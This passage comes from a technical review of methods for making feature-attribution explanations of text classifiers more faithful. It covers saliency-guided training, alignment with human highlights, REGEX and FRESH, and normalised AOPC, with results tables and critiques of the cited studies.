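The results fit this. Averaged over five datasets and five encoders, with one common type of attention, the simplest version lowered the fraction of words needed to change a prediction from 0.32 to 0.17 for scaled attention, but only from 0.44 to 0.39 for raw attention. The share of predictions that changed when only the top-ranked word was deleted rose from 11.7% to 14.0% for scaled attention but fell from 8.4% to 7.3% for raw attention.

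The gains were largest on long texts. For hospital notes averaging 2,180 words, it took about 44 deletions instead of 220 to change the prediction. Scaled attention on the new models also beat occlusion, input times gradient and integrated gradients on the ordinary models in 40 of 50 cases. But the other attribution methods also needed fewer deletions on the new models in most cases, so part of the advantage may come from the new models changing their predictions more readily.

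### Saliency-guided training

Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, use the model's own gradients but leave attention alone. For each training text, the procedure has four steps:

1. Calculate the gradient of the output with respect to each word's embedding and add up its numbers.
2. Rank the words by this sum and replace the lowest-ranked ones with the high-ranking word that came before them.
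3. Run the altered text through the model.
4. Add the divergence between the predictions for the original and altered texts to the loss.

The model learns to give the same prediction without the low-gradient words, which should push their gradients towards zero. Ranking by the sum would be unreliable with BERT, because its normalisation can make every sum close to zero, but Ismail and colleagues used an LSTM for text. The table shows their results for the plain gradient; lower sufficiency is better.

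| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, ordinary → guided (random) | Sufficiency, ordinary → guided (random) |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.200 → 0.240 (0.056) | 0.042 → 0.013 (0.294) |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 0.007 → 0.008 (0.001) | 0.012 → 0.011 (0.003) |
| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.117 → 0.126 (0.058) | 0.420 → 0.387 (0.366) |

The gains on film reviews are clear, but on the other two datasets random scores had better sufficiency than the gradient even after guided training. Ismail and colleagues suggest that the shortened texts may be too unlike the originals.

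The improvement in sufficiency is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because the loss comes close to rewarding sufficiency directly. Hsia and colleagues' experiments exposed this risk. The rise in comprehensiveness is somewhat better evidence, since the loss does not directly reward it.

### Training on human highlights

Human highlights can at least give a model information that it could not learn from the labels. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez penalise only the gradients of features marked as irrelevant. They do not try to enlarge the other gradients, because nobody knows in advance how large those should be.

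One test of this penalty used tiny artificial images that a model could classify by either of two rules, one about the corners and one about the top row. Without the penalty, the network always learned the corner rule. When the corners were marked as irrelevant and the network was penalised for relying on them, it learned the top-row rule instead. This required marks on about 5% of the images, or on only 50 images if every training batch included some of them. Penalising reliance on both rules strongly enough reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. The penalty therefore changed what the network relied on, although the network was small and the experiment's designers knew both rules.

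For text, Liu and Avci (2019) used word lists as the target, according to *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025). They set the target to 1 for known toxic words and 0 for identity terms, and their classifier improved. The zeros are useful because a classifier can otherwise learn to treat a mere mention of a group as toxic. Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2022) trained attention on human explanations for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Ferreira and colleagues list this study among several that report better accuracy on texts from other sources.

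Researchers often credit such gains to greater reliance on the highlighted words. Ferreira and colleagues object that earlier studies mostly checked only the scores they had trained to match the highlights. Those scores should match better after training, so they cannot show whether the model now uses the highlighted words.

### Do other attribution methods change too?

Ferreira and colleagues trained a model related to RoBERTa on sentences from film reviews. In separate experiments, they guided three kinds of score towards human highlights: top-layer attention, input times gradient, and attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers to track how information moves through the whole network. They then checked every model with other methods whose scores they had not guided, including ALTI and DecompX, which use both the attention weights and the vectors those weights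 multiply.

They measured agreement with the highlights by AUC, the chance (in per cent) that a highlighted token has a higher score than an unhighlighted one. Random scores would get 50. In "joint" training they added the alignment loss to the classification loss in the usual way. In "constrained" training they minimised the classification loss while holding the alignment loss close to the lowest value the model could reach:

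$$\min_\theta L \quad \text{subject to} \quad S\big(E(x), t\big) \le b \ \text{on average}.$$

The table shows averages over 15 training runs, with the trained scores in bold. The last column is the average F1 on four datasets from other sources.

| Training | Attention | Rollout | Input × gradient | ALTI | DecompX | F1, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 90.1 |
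| Attention, joint | **78.6** | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 91.0 |
| Rollout, joint | 37.0 | **28.7** | 50.8 | 60.2 | 57.4 | 90.9 |
| Input × gradient, joint | 44.6 | 27.6 | **53.8** | 61.7 | 57.6 | 90.4 |
| Attention, constrained | **87.6** | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 56.8 | 89.8 |
| Rollout, constrained | 63.2 | **89.1** | 67.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 88.1 |
| Input × gradient, constrained | 63.9 | 42.9 | **81.5** | 74.8 | 64.8 | 82.0 |

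Joint training raised attention's AUC by 43 points and ALTI's by 5.5, but the AUCs of DecompX, rollout and input times gradient hardly changed. When Ferreira and colleagues measured AUC layer by layer, they found a change only in the top layer. They conclude that the model met the training objective by adjusting its top layer while the lower layers kept using the same evidence. Forcing attention even closer to the highlights did not raise DecompX's AUC, which stayed at 57.

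Constrained training on rollout did raise the other methods' scores, DecompX from 57.5 to 81.3 and ALTI from 59.0 to 87.9, so the model probably relied more on the highlighted words. A rollout target is harder to match by adjusting one layer, because all the layers contribute to the score. Joint training had barely raised the rollout score, from 27.9 to 28.7. Its alignment loss stayed at 0.064, although the model could reach 0.032 when trained on that loss alone. Increasing $\lambda$ enough to lower the alignment loss raised the classification loss.

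AUC measures agreement with people, and DecompX and ALTI are only attribution methods. A more direct test would delete highlighted and unhighlighted words separately and compare how much the predictions change. The evidence is still fairly strong, because methods that work in different ways agree, and ALTI and DecompX did best on normalised sufficiency and comprehensiveness in the ordinary model. But the experiments cover one pretrained model and one task, and the highlights for the training sentences came from a heuristic rather than from annotators marking evidence in each sentence.

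### Does relying on highlighted words improve accuracy elsewhere?

In Ferreira and colleagues' results, the models that relied most on the highlighted words did worst on texts from other sources. Constrained training lowered average F1 on these texts from 90.1 to 88.1 with rollout and to 82.0 with input times gradient. The 82.0 average includes very unstable results on long film reviews, where F1 averaged 75.8 with a standard deviation of 15.1. Accuracy also fell on the original kind of text, from 94.4 to 91.1 with rollout, so the constraint made the classifiers worse in general.

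Joint training on attention raised F1 on all four outside datasets, by 0.2 to 2.1 points. The largest gain, on long film reviews, is only about 1.6 times its standard error. Ferreira and colleagues attribute much of the average improvement to fewer training runs ending badly. Joint training on rollout gave almost the same average gain, even though the scores from all the attribution methods changed little. Greater reliance on the highlighted words therefore probably does not explain either gain. Across training runs, agreement with the highlights also did not predict F1 on outside texts.

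This doesn't show that relying moderately on human evidence is harmful. The constraint pushes the scores of all unhighlighted words close to their minimum, and a classifier may need some of those words to interpret the highlighted ones. A looser constraint might work better, or one that applies only to clearly misleading words, such as the identity terms in Liu and Avci's study.

### Targets from a larger model

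*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* replaces the annotators with a larger language model. It trains RoBERTa to recognise what a user wants, such as setting an alarm or checking one. LIME tends to highlight "alarm" for both requests, so a model trained on LIME's scores may confuse them. The researchers gave Llama-3-8B the task instructions and the full list of classes, masked random sets of words, and fitted a linear model to the changes in its probability for the correct class. Because the prompt lists all the classes, the larger model should respond more to words such as "check" that distinguish similar requests.

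They combined these scores with LIME scores from the same large model and integrated gradients from an ordinary RoBERTa, taking either the average or the maximum. They then trained a new RoBERTa to bring its integrated gradients close to this combined target. Unlike attention weights, integrated gradients must add up to the change in the model's output, so the model cannot match the target just by rescaling vectors inside the network.

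The table shows the results on Banking77, a set of customers' questions to a bank, with the full training data. Lower sufficiency is better.

| Target | Accuracy | Accuracy on adversarial texts | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6 | 70.3 | 56.7 | 35.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 93.0 | 77.9 | 61.8 | 32.8 |
| LIME | 92.8 | 75.9 | 62.9 | 32.2 |
| Scores from prompts with the class list | 93.4 | 78.2 | 68.0 | 24.3 |
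| Combined | 93.5 | 85.0 | 68.2 | 24.0 |

The adversarial texts contain added or substituted keywords from a class that is easily confused with the correct one. The researchers used their own scores to choose those keywords and classes, which may favour models trained on the same scores. Any such advantage cannot explain the whole improvement, because the integrated-gradients target alone raised adversarial accuracy by 7.6 points.

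That result is surprising because the integrated-gradients target came from a RoBERTa trained on the same data, so it contained no outside information. With only five training examples per class, this target raised ordinary accuracy on Banking77 from 74.0 to 79.1, slightly more than the combined target did. The study warns that such a target inherits the first model's biases. The benefit may come from restricting the model at all rather than from the quality of the target. Training on shuffled scores would test this, but the main comparisons don't include it. They also evaluate the explanations only by comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which may have changed because the new model responds differently to missing words. Two other datasets of user requests, with five examples per class, also showed gains, though mostly smaller than those on the full Banking77 data.

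In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Piratla and Wicker (2025) start from the problem that unreliable attribution scores are a poor training target. Their method makes the scores more stable and discourages the model from relying on features that annotations mark as irrelevant. They report 20% fewer misclassifications than the best earlier methods across their experiments, which include language tasks, and emphasise that annotation quality matters more than quantity. Fewer misclassifications suggest that a model has stopped using a misleading feature, but they do not show that its attribution scores have become more faithful.

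## What did the combined method, REGEX, achieve?

REGEX adds an input-gradient penalty, virtual adversarial training and attention alignment to the ordinary training loss. Li and colleagues expected the combination to help because they suspect that fragile models are one cause of unfaithful explanations. They fine-tuned BERT with REGEX on six datasets and tested five attribution methods on each, making their study broader than most work on these training changes for text.

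### One training step

For each batch of texts, training goes through seven steps:

1. Run the texts through BERT to get the classification loss and the attention weights.
2. Backpropagate the loss to the embeddings. The L2 norm of this gradient, plus the L2 norm of the model's weights, gives the term $L_{gr}$.
3. Take two gradient steps to find the small change to the embeddings that alters the model's output most. The size of that alteration gives the term $L_{at}$.
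4. Compute integrated gradients for the correct label from a baseline of zeros, and score each token by the L2 norm over its embedding.
5. Mask the 15% of tokens with the lowest scores (three tokens in a 20-token sentence) and run the masked text through BERT.
6. Compare the attention on the original text $x$ and on the masked text $\tilde{x}$ with the scores from step 4:

$$L_{kl} = D_{KL}\big(\text{att}(x);\, \text{IG}(x)\big) + D_{KL}\big(\text{att}(\tilde{x});\, \text{IG}(x)\big).$$

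7. Adjust the model's weights to lower the weighted sum

$$L = L_{classify} + 0.01\,L_{gr} + 0.5\,L_{at} + 0.01\,L_{kl}.$$

The alignment terms get little weight. In the earlier example, "Slow, superb film", the divergence between attention and integrated gradients was 0.78, which would add 0.008 to the loss, compared with a classification loss of 0.26 for that review.

Neither divergence compares predictions, though Li and colleagues write that the alignment should make the model predict similarly on the original and the masked text. REGEX therefore doesn't reward sufficiency as directly as saliency-guided training does, so a rise in its sufficiency is somewhat better evidence.

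The gradient penalty uses the unsquared norm, so by the first-order argument given earlier, a weight of 0.01 corresponds to an attacker who may shift the embeddings by a distance of 0.01. The virtual adversarial term follows *SMART* (2019), which introduced this kind of smoothing for fine-tuning language models. Its stated limit on the shift is only $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$. With two classes, the divergence is at most about $\tfrac18 \epsilon^2 \lVert \nabla z \rVert^2$, so it would reach 0.01 only if the gradient of the score $z$ had a norm of at least about 28,000. The code may have allowed larger shifts, since the stated step size of $10^{-3}$ is 100 times the limit, but if it didn't, virtual adversarial training can have contributed very little.

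Li and colleagues report that REGEX makes training take 2.1 times as long but does not slow prediction. The training figure is surprisingly low. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that a gradient penalty alone slightly more than doubled the time per batch, and integrated gradients with the 50 points that Li and colleagues specify needs about 50 forward and backward passes per text. Li and colleagues may have used fewer points during training.

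### Results on the six datasets

Three of the datasets have two classes and contain sentences from film reviews (SST), long film reviews (IMDB) and Yelp reviews. The other three contain Amazon reviews of digital music, pantry goods and musical instruments, each labelled negative, neutral or positive. Li and colleagues kept or removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averaged the normalised scores. Each cell shows the plain model's score, then REGEX's, and higher is better for both measures.

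**Sufficiency**

| Dataset | Scaled attention | DeepLIFT | Attention | Input × gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.51 → 0.68 | 0.42 → 0.71 | 0.42 → 0.48 | 0.40 → 0.49 | 0.41 → 0.49 |
| IMDB | 0.55 → 0.82 | 0.36 → 0.80 | 0.46 → 0.51 | 0.36 → 0.54 | 0.36 → 0.53 |
| Yelp | 0.32 → 0.82 | 0.29 → 0.82 | 0.31 → 0.59 | 0.24 → 0.53 | 0.25 → 0.53 |
| Digital music | 0.56 → 0.73 | 0.31 → 0.66 | 0.34 → 0.55 | 0.41 → 0.60 | 0.39 → 0.62 |
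| Pantry | 0.46 → 0.79 | 0.19 → 0.82 | 0.36 → 0.56 | 0.28 → 0.54 | 0.27 → 0.52 |
| Instruments | 0.34 → 0.82 | 0.21 → 0.82 | 0.18 → 0.58 | 0.18 → 0.59 | 0.17 → 0.58 |

**Comprehensiveness**

| Dataset | Scaled attention | DeepLIFT | Attention | Input × gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.39 → 0.56 | 0.25 → 0.52 | 0.22 → 0.41 | 0.26 → 0.43 | 0.26 → 0.43 |
| IMDB | 0.48 → 0.71 | 0.25 → 0.62 | 0.31 → 0.39 | 0.23 → 0.31 | 0.24 → 0.32 |
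| Yelp | 0.20 → 0.64 | 0.16 → 0.63 | 0.14 → 0.39 | 0.15 → 0.24 | 0.16 → 0.23 |
| Digital music | 0.32 → 0.60 | 0.10 → 0.21 | 0.14 → 0.12 | 0.16 → 0.26 | 0.17 → 0.24 |
| Pantry | 0.42 → 0.50 | 0.15 → 0.52 | 0.31 → 0.14 | 0.25 → 0.16 | 0.25 → 0.17 |
| Instruments | 0.52 → 0.58 | 0.29 → 0.56 | 0.26 → 0.22 | 0.28 → 0.18 | 0.29 → 0.19 |

REGEX raised sufficiency in all 30 cases and comprehensiveness in 23. DeepLIFT improved the most. On five of the six datasets, it went from well behind scaled attention to roughly level with it. On the pantry reviews, DeepLIFT's sufficiency more than quadrupled.

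All seven falls in comprehensiveness are on Amazon reviews, and they contradict the abstract, where Li and colleagues claim improvements "in all settings". They are more careful in the body of the paper, where they mention falls for attention and integrated gradients on some datasets. Comprehensiveness also fell for input times gradient on two of the three Amazon datasets, by about as much as it did for integrated gradients.

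The Amazon scores are probably less reliable, because one class makes up 87% to 94% of the training texts in each dataset. A classifier trained on such data may well give that class a high probability even for an empty text. The null difference is then small for most reviews, and because both measures divide by it, small changes in probability can produce large changes in the normalised scores.

The plain model's scores are identical to those that Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) published for BERT on the same six datasets in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*. Li and colleagues do not say that they reused these scores, but two separate experiments would be very unlikely to agree on every figure. If they did reuse them, REGEX and the plain model differ in more than the training method. Chrysostomou and Aletras trained for three passes over the data, not ten, and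 averaged over rationales of 2%, 10%, 20% and 50%. Shorter rationales usually lower both scores, so the different lengths probably put REGEX at a disadvantage. The effect of the longer training is less clear.

Even if the settings matched, the gains would not be enough to show that the explanations became more faithful. Edin and colleagues list REGEX among eleven studies that compare AOPC between models, which they consider invalid. On the instrument reviews, even random attribution's sufficiency score more than tripled.

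There is better evidence that REGEX made the predictions more robust. Li and colleagues attacked 400 long film reviews with small edits such as contractions and changed names. The attack reversed 12 of the REGEX model's correct predictions and 45 of the plain model's. On the unaltered reviews, the REGEX model was less accurate, at 93.0% compared with 96.0%. On the full test sets, however, its F1 was within a point of the plain model's on SST, IMDB and Yelp, and one to two points higher on the Amazon reviews. Because the edits were mild, the test does not show how robust REGEX would be against an attack that searches for synonyms of the most important words.

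### Which parts of the method matter?

Li and colleagues retrained BERT on SST with parts of REGEX removed. The table also includes the plain model for comparison. A dash means they report no F1.

| Training | DeepLIFT, sufficiency | DeepLIFT, comprehensiveness | Scaled attention, sufficiency | Scaled attention, comprehensiveness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 90.1 |
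| Alignment only | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 90.6 |
| Alignment and gradient penalty | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.39 | – |
| Alignment and virtual adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.57 | – |
| Gradient penalty and virtual adversarial training | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 85.2 |
| All three (REGEX) | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 89.7 |

Alignment alone did not improve these scores. Sufficiency stayed about the same, and comprehensiveness fell below the plain model's. The two robustness terms without alignment account for most of REGEX's improvement, including 0.22 of DeepLIFT's 0.29 gain in sufficiency. This is consistent with the earlier argument that matching attention to integrated gradients gives no reason to expect more faithful scores.

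Alignment may still be useful for other reasons. Adding it to the two robustness terms raised the comprehensiveness of raw attention from 0.27 to 0.41, as expected, since the alignment terms train attention directly. It also raised F1 from 85.2 to 89.7. The standard deviation of F1 between runs was 2.8 without alignment and 0.05 for the full method, so a few bad runs could explain the lower average. But a developer who left out the alignment terms to save computing might get a less accurate classifier.

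The main text treats the two robustness terms as a unit, but the appendix reports them separately. When training already included alignment, either robustness term alone lowered DeepLIFT's sufficiency by about 0.10, and only the two together produced the large gain described earlier. For scaled attention, virtual adversarial training without the gradient penalty was enough to bring comprehensiveness to 0.57, slightly above the full method. Whether the gradient penalty is necessary therefore depends on the attribution method.

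Random variation may explain part of this pattern. Li and colleagues also did not train a model with only the gradient penalty or only virtual adversarial training, so the experiment can't show how either one alone affects an ordinary classifier.

Li and colleagues also tried other target scores for the alignment. Combining the numbers in each embedding with the L2 norm usually gave better results than taking their mean. With integrated gradients as the target, for instance, DeepLIFT's sufficiency was 0.71 with the L2 norm and 0.45 with the mean. This may be because BERT's normalisation can make the mean almost meaningless. However, F1 was lower with the L2 norm than with the mean for all four attribution methods they tried as targets. For integrated gradients, it fell from 91.6 to 89.7.

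They also varied the weight of the alignment terms. Sufficiency was best at 0.01, the value they adopted, and comprehensiveness was best at 0.001. They say they chose their settings on the development set, but not which measure they used. If they chose by faithfulness scores, the tuning gave REGEX a small advantage over a plain model that wasn't tuned that way.

### Do explanations change less between seeds?

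Li and colleagues repeated the retraining test that Zafar and colleagues introduced. They trained four models that differed only in their random starting weights, then used Jaccard similarity to compare the models' top 25% of tokens under scaled attention.

In an example of low similarity from Zafar and colleagues, two models classified as positive a sentence that calls a film "a deftly wrought suspense yarn". One model's explanation highlighted "substance", "rather", "at", "yarn", "coloring" and "movie". The other's highlighted "heart", "suspense", "at", "yarn" and two fragments of "deftly". The explanations share two of ten distinct tokens, a similarity of 0.20.

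Four models form six pairs. The table gives average similarities, calculated from the figures for the individual pairs.

| Model | Two trained models, plain → REGEX | Trained and untrained, plain → REGEX |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.36 → 0.49 | 0.20 → 0.20 |
| RoBERTa (large) | 0.40 → 0.54 | 0.23 → 0.23 |

Two BERT models trained with different seeds share about 66% of their highlighted tokens after REGEX, compared with 53% after ordinary training. Similarity rose for all six pairs of each kind of model, though for one BERT pair it rose only from 0.44 to 0.45.

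In the comparison with an untrained model, whose top layers are random, a lower similarity between explanations is better. REGEX made no consistent difference on this test. For BERT, the similarity fell for two of the four trained models and rose slightly for the other two, though Li and colleagues claim consistent gains on both tests. The mixed results do help to rule out the possibility that REGEX improved stability merely by making attention follow a fixed pattern, such as favouring the start of a text. If it had, its explanations might also have become more similar to the untrained model's.

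The test measures only stability, so it cannot establish Li and colleagues' conclusion that more faithful explanations are also more stable. REGEX may have led the four models to rely on more similar words, in which case faithful explanations of them should also be more similar. Or the models may differ as much as before, while their attention weights agree more because each model learned to match a similar target.

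### Classifiers trained only on the rationales

Another way to judge a rationale is to see whether a new classifier can do the task with nothing else. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, developed a procedure for this called FRESH, which has three parts:

- **Support model.** An ordinary classifier reads the full text, and an attribution method scores its tokens.
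- **Extractor.** A rule, such as keeping the top 20% of tokens, turns the scores into a rationale. One can also train a separate model to pick out the rationale.
- **Classifier.** A new model learns the task from the rationales and never sees the rest of the text.

The rationale is certain to be faithful to the new classifier, but only in the sense that the new classifier used no other words. Jain and colleagues say explicitly that the scores don't have to identify what the support model relied on, so FRESH can show that REGEX's highlights are useful, but not that they explain the REGEX model.

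Li and colleagues used plain and REGEX models as support models and trained new BERT classifiers on the top-scoring tokens. The table shows the new classifiers' F1 scores, with results for the plain support model first. The "full text" column gives the support models' own F1 scores.

| Dataset (share of tokens kept) | Full text | Scaled attention | DeepLIFT | Attention | Input × gradient | Integrated gradients |
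|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (20%) | 90.1 → 89.7 | 87.7 → 88.9 | 84.4 → 87.3 | 81.1 → 83.0 | 76.3 → 77.8 | 76.8 → 77.8 |
| IMDB (2%) | 91.1 → 91.3 | 87.9 → 88.9 | 87.2 → 87.6 | 80.4 → 79.2 | 59.8 → 59.1 | 59.7 → 59.1 |
| Yelp (10%) | 96.9 → 96.1 | 94.0 → 96.3 | 93.6 → 97.1 | 90.4 → 87.1 | 70.5 → 71.2 | 71.9 → 71.2 |
| Digital music (20%) | 70.6 → 72.4 | 66.1 → 67.9 | 65.8 → 67.5 | 63.4 → 62.5 | 51.9 → 48.3 | 65.8 → 48.3 |
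| Pantry (20%) | 70.2 → 71.3 | 67.3 → 67.8 | 67.2 → 68.0 | 62.6 → 59.6 | 48.6 → 50.3 | 48.7 → 50.3 |
| Instruments (20%) | 71.5 → 72.9 | 69.8 → 69.5 | 69.7 → 70.7 | 62.1 → 63.1 | 45.6 → 47.5 | 48.6 → 47.5 |

REGEX improved the new classifiers on all six datasets with DeepLIFT and on five with scaled attention, but the classifiers got worse on four with raw attention. They did well on long film reviews with only about five words per review.

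These gains are much smaller than the gains in sufficiency. On long film reviews, DeepLIFT's sufficiency rose from 0.36 to 0.80, but the F1 of a classifier trained on its highlights rose only from 87.2 to 87.6, so the highlights were already nearly as informative before REGEX. Much of the rise in sufficiency may therefore come from a change in how the model responds to a few isolated words, rather than from better highlights.

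Oddly, with DeepLIFT on Yelp, a classifier given a tenth of each review did better than either model given the full text. The selected words may carry information about the support model's prediction, since that prediction is based on the full review and the attribution method selects words that support it. The new classifier can combine this information with the content of the words themselves, so a high F1 would then partly reflect how good the support model is.

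Chrysostomou and Aletras expected faithfulness scores to predict how well such classifiers do, but found no clear relationship. They ranked the attribution methods by sufficiency and by the F1 of the resulting classifiers. When they trained and tested on the same kind of text, the correlation between the two rankings varied from 0.97 on SST to −0.11 on digital music.

Some of the figures are also suspect. With REGEX, the results for input times gradient and integrated gradients are identical in every row, and in the appendix even their standard deviations match. A copying error, or one set of rationales used twice, seems more likely than a real match. With a baseline of zeros, BERT's normalisation can make the two methods rank tokens in the same way, but their sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores differ slightly on several datasets, so their rankings cannot always have been the same.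 The plain model's 65.8 for integrated gradients on digital music is suspect too, because it repeats the DeepLIFT figure, as it does in the results of Chrysostomou and Aletras, and is far above what integrated gradients achieved on the other Amazon reviews. The apparent fall from 65.8 to 48.3 is therefore probably not real.

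## Can faithfulness scores be compared before and after retraining?

REGEX's gains, like most of the evidence for the other training changes, come from comparing the scores of two different models. Edin and colleagues argue that such comparisons are invalid because comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend on the model as well as on the explanation. They consider eleven studies affected, including REGEX, the TextRank study by Chrysostomou and Aletras, and the masked-text experiments of Hase and colleagues. The same objection applies to Yoo and Qi's AOPC gains from adversarial training, though Edin and colleagues don't list them.

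### Perfect explanations with different scores

The argument starts with the earlier four-word linear model and a second one with different weights:

$$f_1(x) = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4,$$

$$f_2(x) = 0.0x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4.$$

Both models output 1 when all four words are present. The weights are the correct attribution scores, so each model has a perfect explanation. To measure comprehensiveness, Edin and colleagues remove the words one at a time, starting with the highest score, and average the drop in output over all four steps. To measure sufficiency, they start with the lowest score, so a lower average drop is better.

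| Model and order of removal | Drop after 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$, highest first | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| $f_2$, highest first | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| $f_1$, lowest first | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| $f_2$, lowest first | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.35 |

The second model scores better on both measures, even though both explanations are correct. It relies mostly on one word, so its output falls sooner when that word is removed first and later when it is removed last. Even a flawed explanation of the second model can score better than the perfect explanation of the first. If the flawed explanation swaps the top two words, the drops are 0.2, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.775.

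Edin and colleagues suspect that Chrysostomou and Aletras's measure, which counts how many words must be deleted before the prediction changes, has the same weakness. If the prediction changes when the output falls below 0.5, this takes two deletions in the first model and one in the second.

Comprehensiveness also depends on how a model combines words. Edin and colleagues compare the earlier "or" model, $0.7(x_1 \lor x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \lor x_4)$, with an "and" model that responds to a pair only if both words are present. They tried every order of removal. The "or" model's AOPC ranges from 0.325 to 0.60, because removing one word of a pair has no effect until the other is removed too. The "and" model's ranges from 0.65 to 0.925, because removing either word eliminates the pair's contribution. The worst ranking of words for the "and" model therefore gets a higher comprehensiveness than the best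 ranking for the "or" model.

### Rescaling by the best and worst orders

Normalised AOPC, or NAOPC, expresses a score as a position between these limits:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lower limit}}{\text{upper limit} - \text{lower limit}}.$$

This is the form in the paper's algorithm. The equation in the text subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, which is presumably a misprint because it would give values between −1 and 0. The best possible comprehensiveness is now 1 for every model, and the best possible sufficiency is 0. The perfect explanations of the two linear models both get a comprehensiveness of 1, and the flawed explanation of the second model gets 0.77.

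The exact version tries all $N!$ orders in which one can remove $N$ words. A 12-word text has about 479 million orders. They pass through only 4,096 different altered texts, so a program that stored the model's outputs could manage with far fewer forward passes, but that number still doubles with each extra word. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues approximate the limits with beam search:

1. Start with the full text and try removing each word.
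2. Keep the $B$ partial orders with the largest total drop so far, where $B$ is the beam size.
3. Extend each of these by every word that remains, and again keep the best $B$.
4. Continue until no words are left, and divide the best total by $N$ to get the upper limit.
5. Repeat the search, keeping the smallest totals, to get the lower limit.

This takes about $BN^2$ forward passes, compared with $N$ for ordinary AOPC. For a text of 100 words and a beam size of 5, that is about 50,000 passes instead of 100. Edin and colleagues needed around a minute for such a text with BERT on an A100 GPU, and about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens. Researchers can reuse the limits for every attribution method they test on the same model and texts.

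A narrow beam can miss the true limits. Suppose the beam size is 1 and the search on the "or" model happens to remove $x_3$ first. Removing $x_4$ then causes the largest drop, so the search ends with an upper limit of 0.40 instead of 0.60. Edin and colleagues choose a size by doubling the beam until the limits change by no more than a set amount. A size of 5 was enough for most of their datasets, but short news texts needed 1,000, which takes about 1.4 million passes for a text of 37 words. They suspect that the news classifiers' output changes only when several words are removed together, as in the "or" model.

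### How often does normalisation change the ranking?

The limits also differ between real classifiers. Edin and colleagues tested twelve public models based on BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and a smaller version of BERT. On Yelp reviews of up to 12 words, the upper limit averaged about 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp reviews and about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews. An AOPC of 0.25 would be close to the upper limit for the RoBERTa model but far below it for the BERT model.

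These two models differ in both architecture and training data, and Edin and colleagues did not test a pair that differed only in training method. Their results therefore don't show how far a gradient penalty or adversarial training would move the limits. They still recommend normalising, even when two models differ only in their random seed.

They then ranked models and attribution methods with and without normalisation, and compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical.

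| Texts | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Long film reviews | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Sentence pairs | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| News topics | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The rankings of attribution methods within a model mostly stayed the same. Rescaling cannot change them on a single text, because it subtracts the same number from every method's score and divides by the same number. It can change them only when scores are averaged over texts with different limits.

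The rankings of models changed more, though less than the paper's summary suggests. If there are no ties, the share of pairs that swap places is $(1-\tau)/2$. On the three kinds of review, normalisation reversed about 4% to 7% of the comparisons between models for comprehensiveness and 14% to 29% for sufficiency. On news topics it reversed 38% of comparisons for comprehensiveness, though this is based on only three models. A published difference in comprehensiveness between two review classifiers would therefore probably keep its direction after normalisation, while a difference in sufficiency is less likely to. Models with close scores are presumably the most likely to swap places.

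The objection doesn't affect comparisons of several attribution methods on one model. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) tested whether six measures favour relatively faithful explanations over random ones, and found that sufficiency and comprehensiveness did best. But Zhao and Aletras got much worse results with the normalised versions.

### Is NAOPC itself comparable between models?

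NAOPC gives every model the same best and worst scores, but it does not give random attribution the same score in every model. One can calculate this for the four small models by averaging over all the orders of removal:

| Model | Lower limit | Upper limit | Random attribution, AOPC | Random attribution, NAOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.50 |
| $f_2$ | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.625 | 0.50 |
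| "Or" model | 0.325 | 0.60 | 0.417 | 0.33 |
| "And" model | 0.65 | 0.925 | 0.833 | 0.67 |

If retraining made a model behave less like the "or" model and more like the "and" model, a meaningless explanation would score higher on comprehensiveness even after normalisation. Researchers should therefore report the score of random attribution alongside NAOPC. They should also be careful with models that rely on all the words about equally, because the limits are then close together and the division magnifies tiny differences. If the limits coincide, NAOPC is undefined.

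Robust training could raise NAOPC even if the explanations were no better at ranking the words that matter on ordinary texts. Finding the upper limit means searching for the deletions that damage the prediction most, much as an adversarial attack would. In an ordinary classifier, this search may find odd combinations of deletions that happen to disrupt the prediction. Robust training could make those combinations harmless, which would lower the upper limit and so could raise NAOPC.

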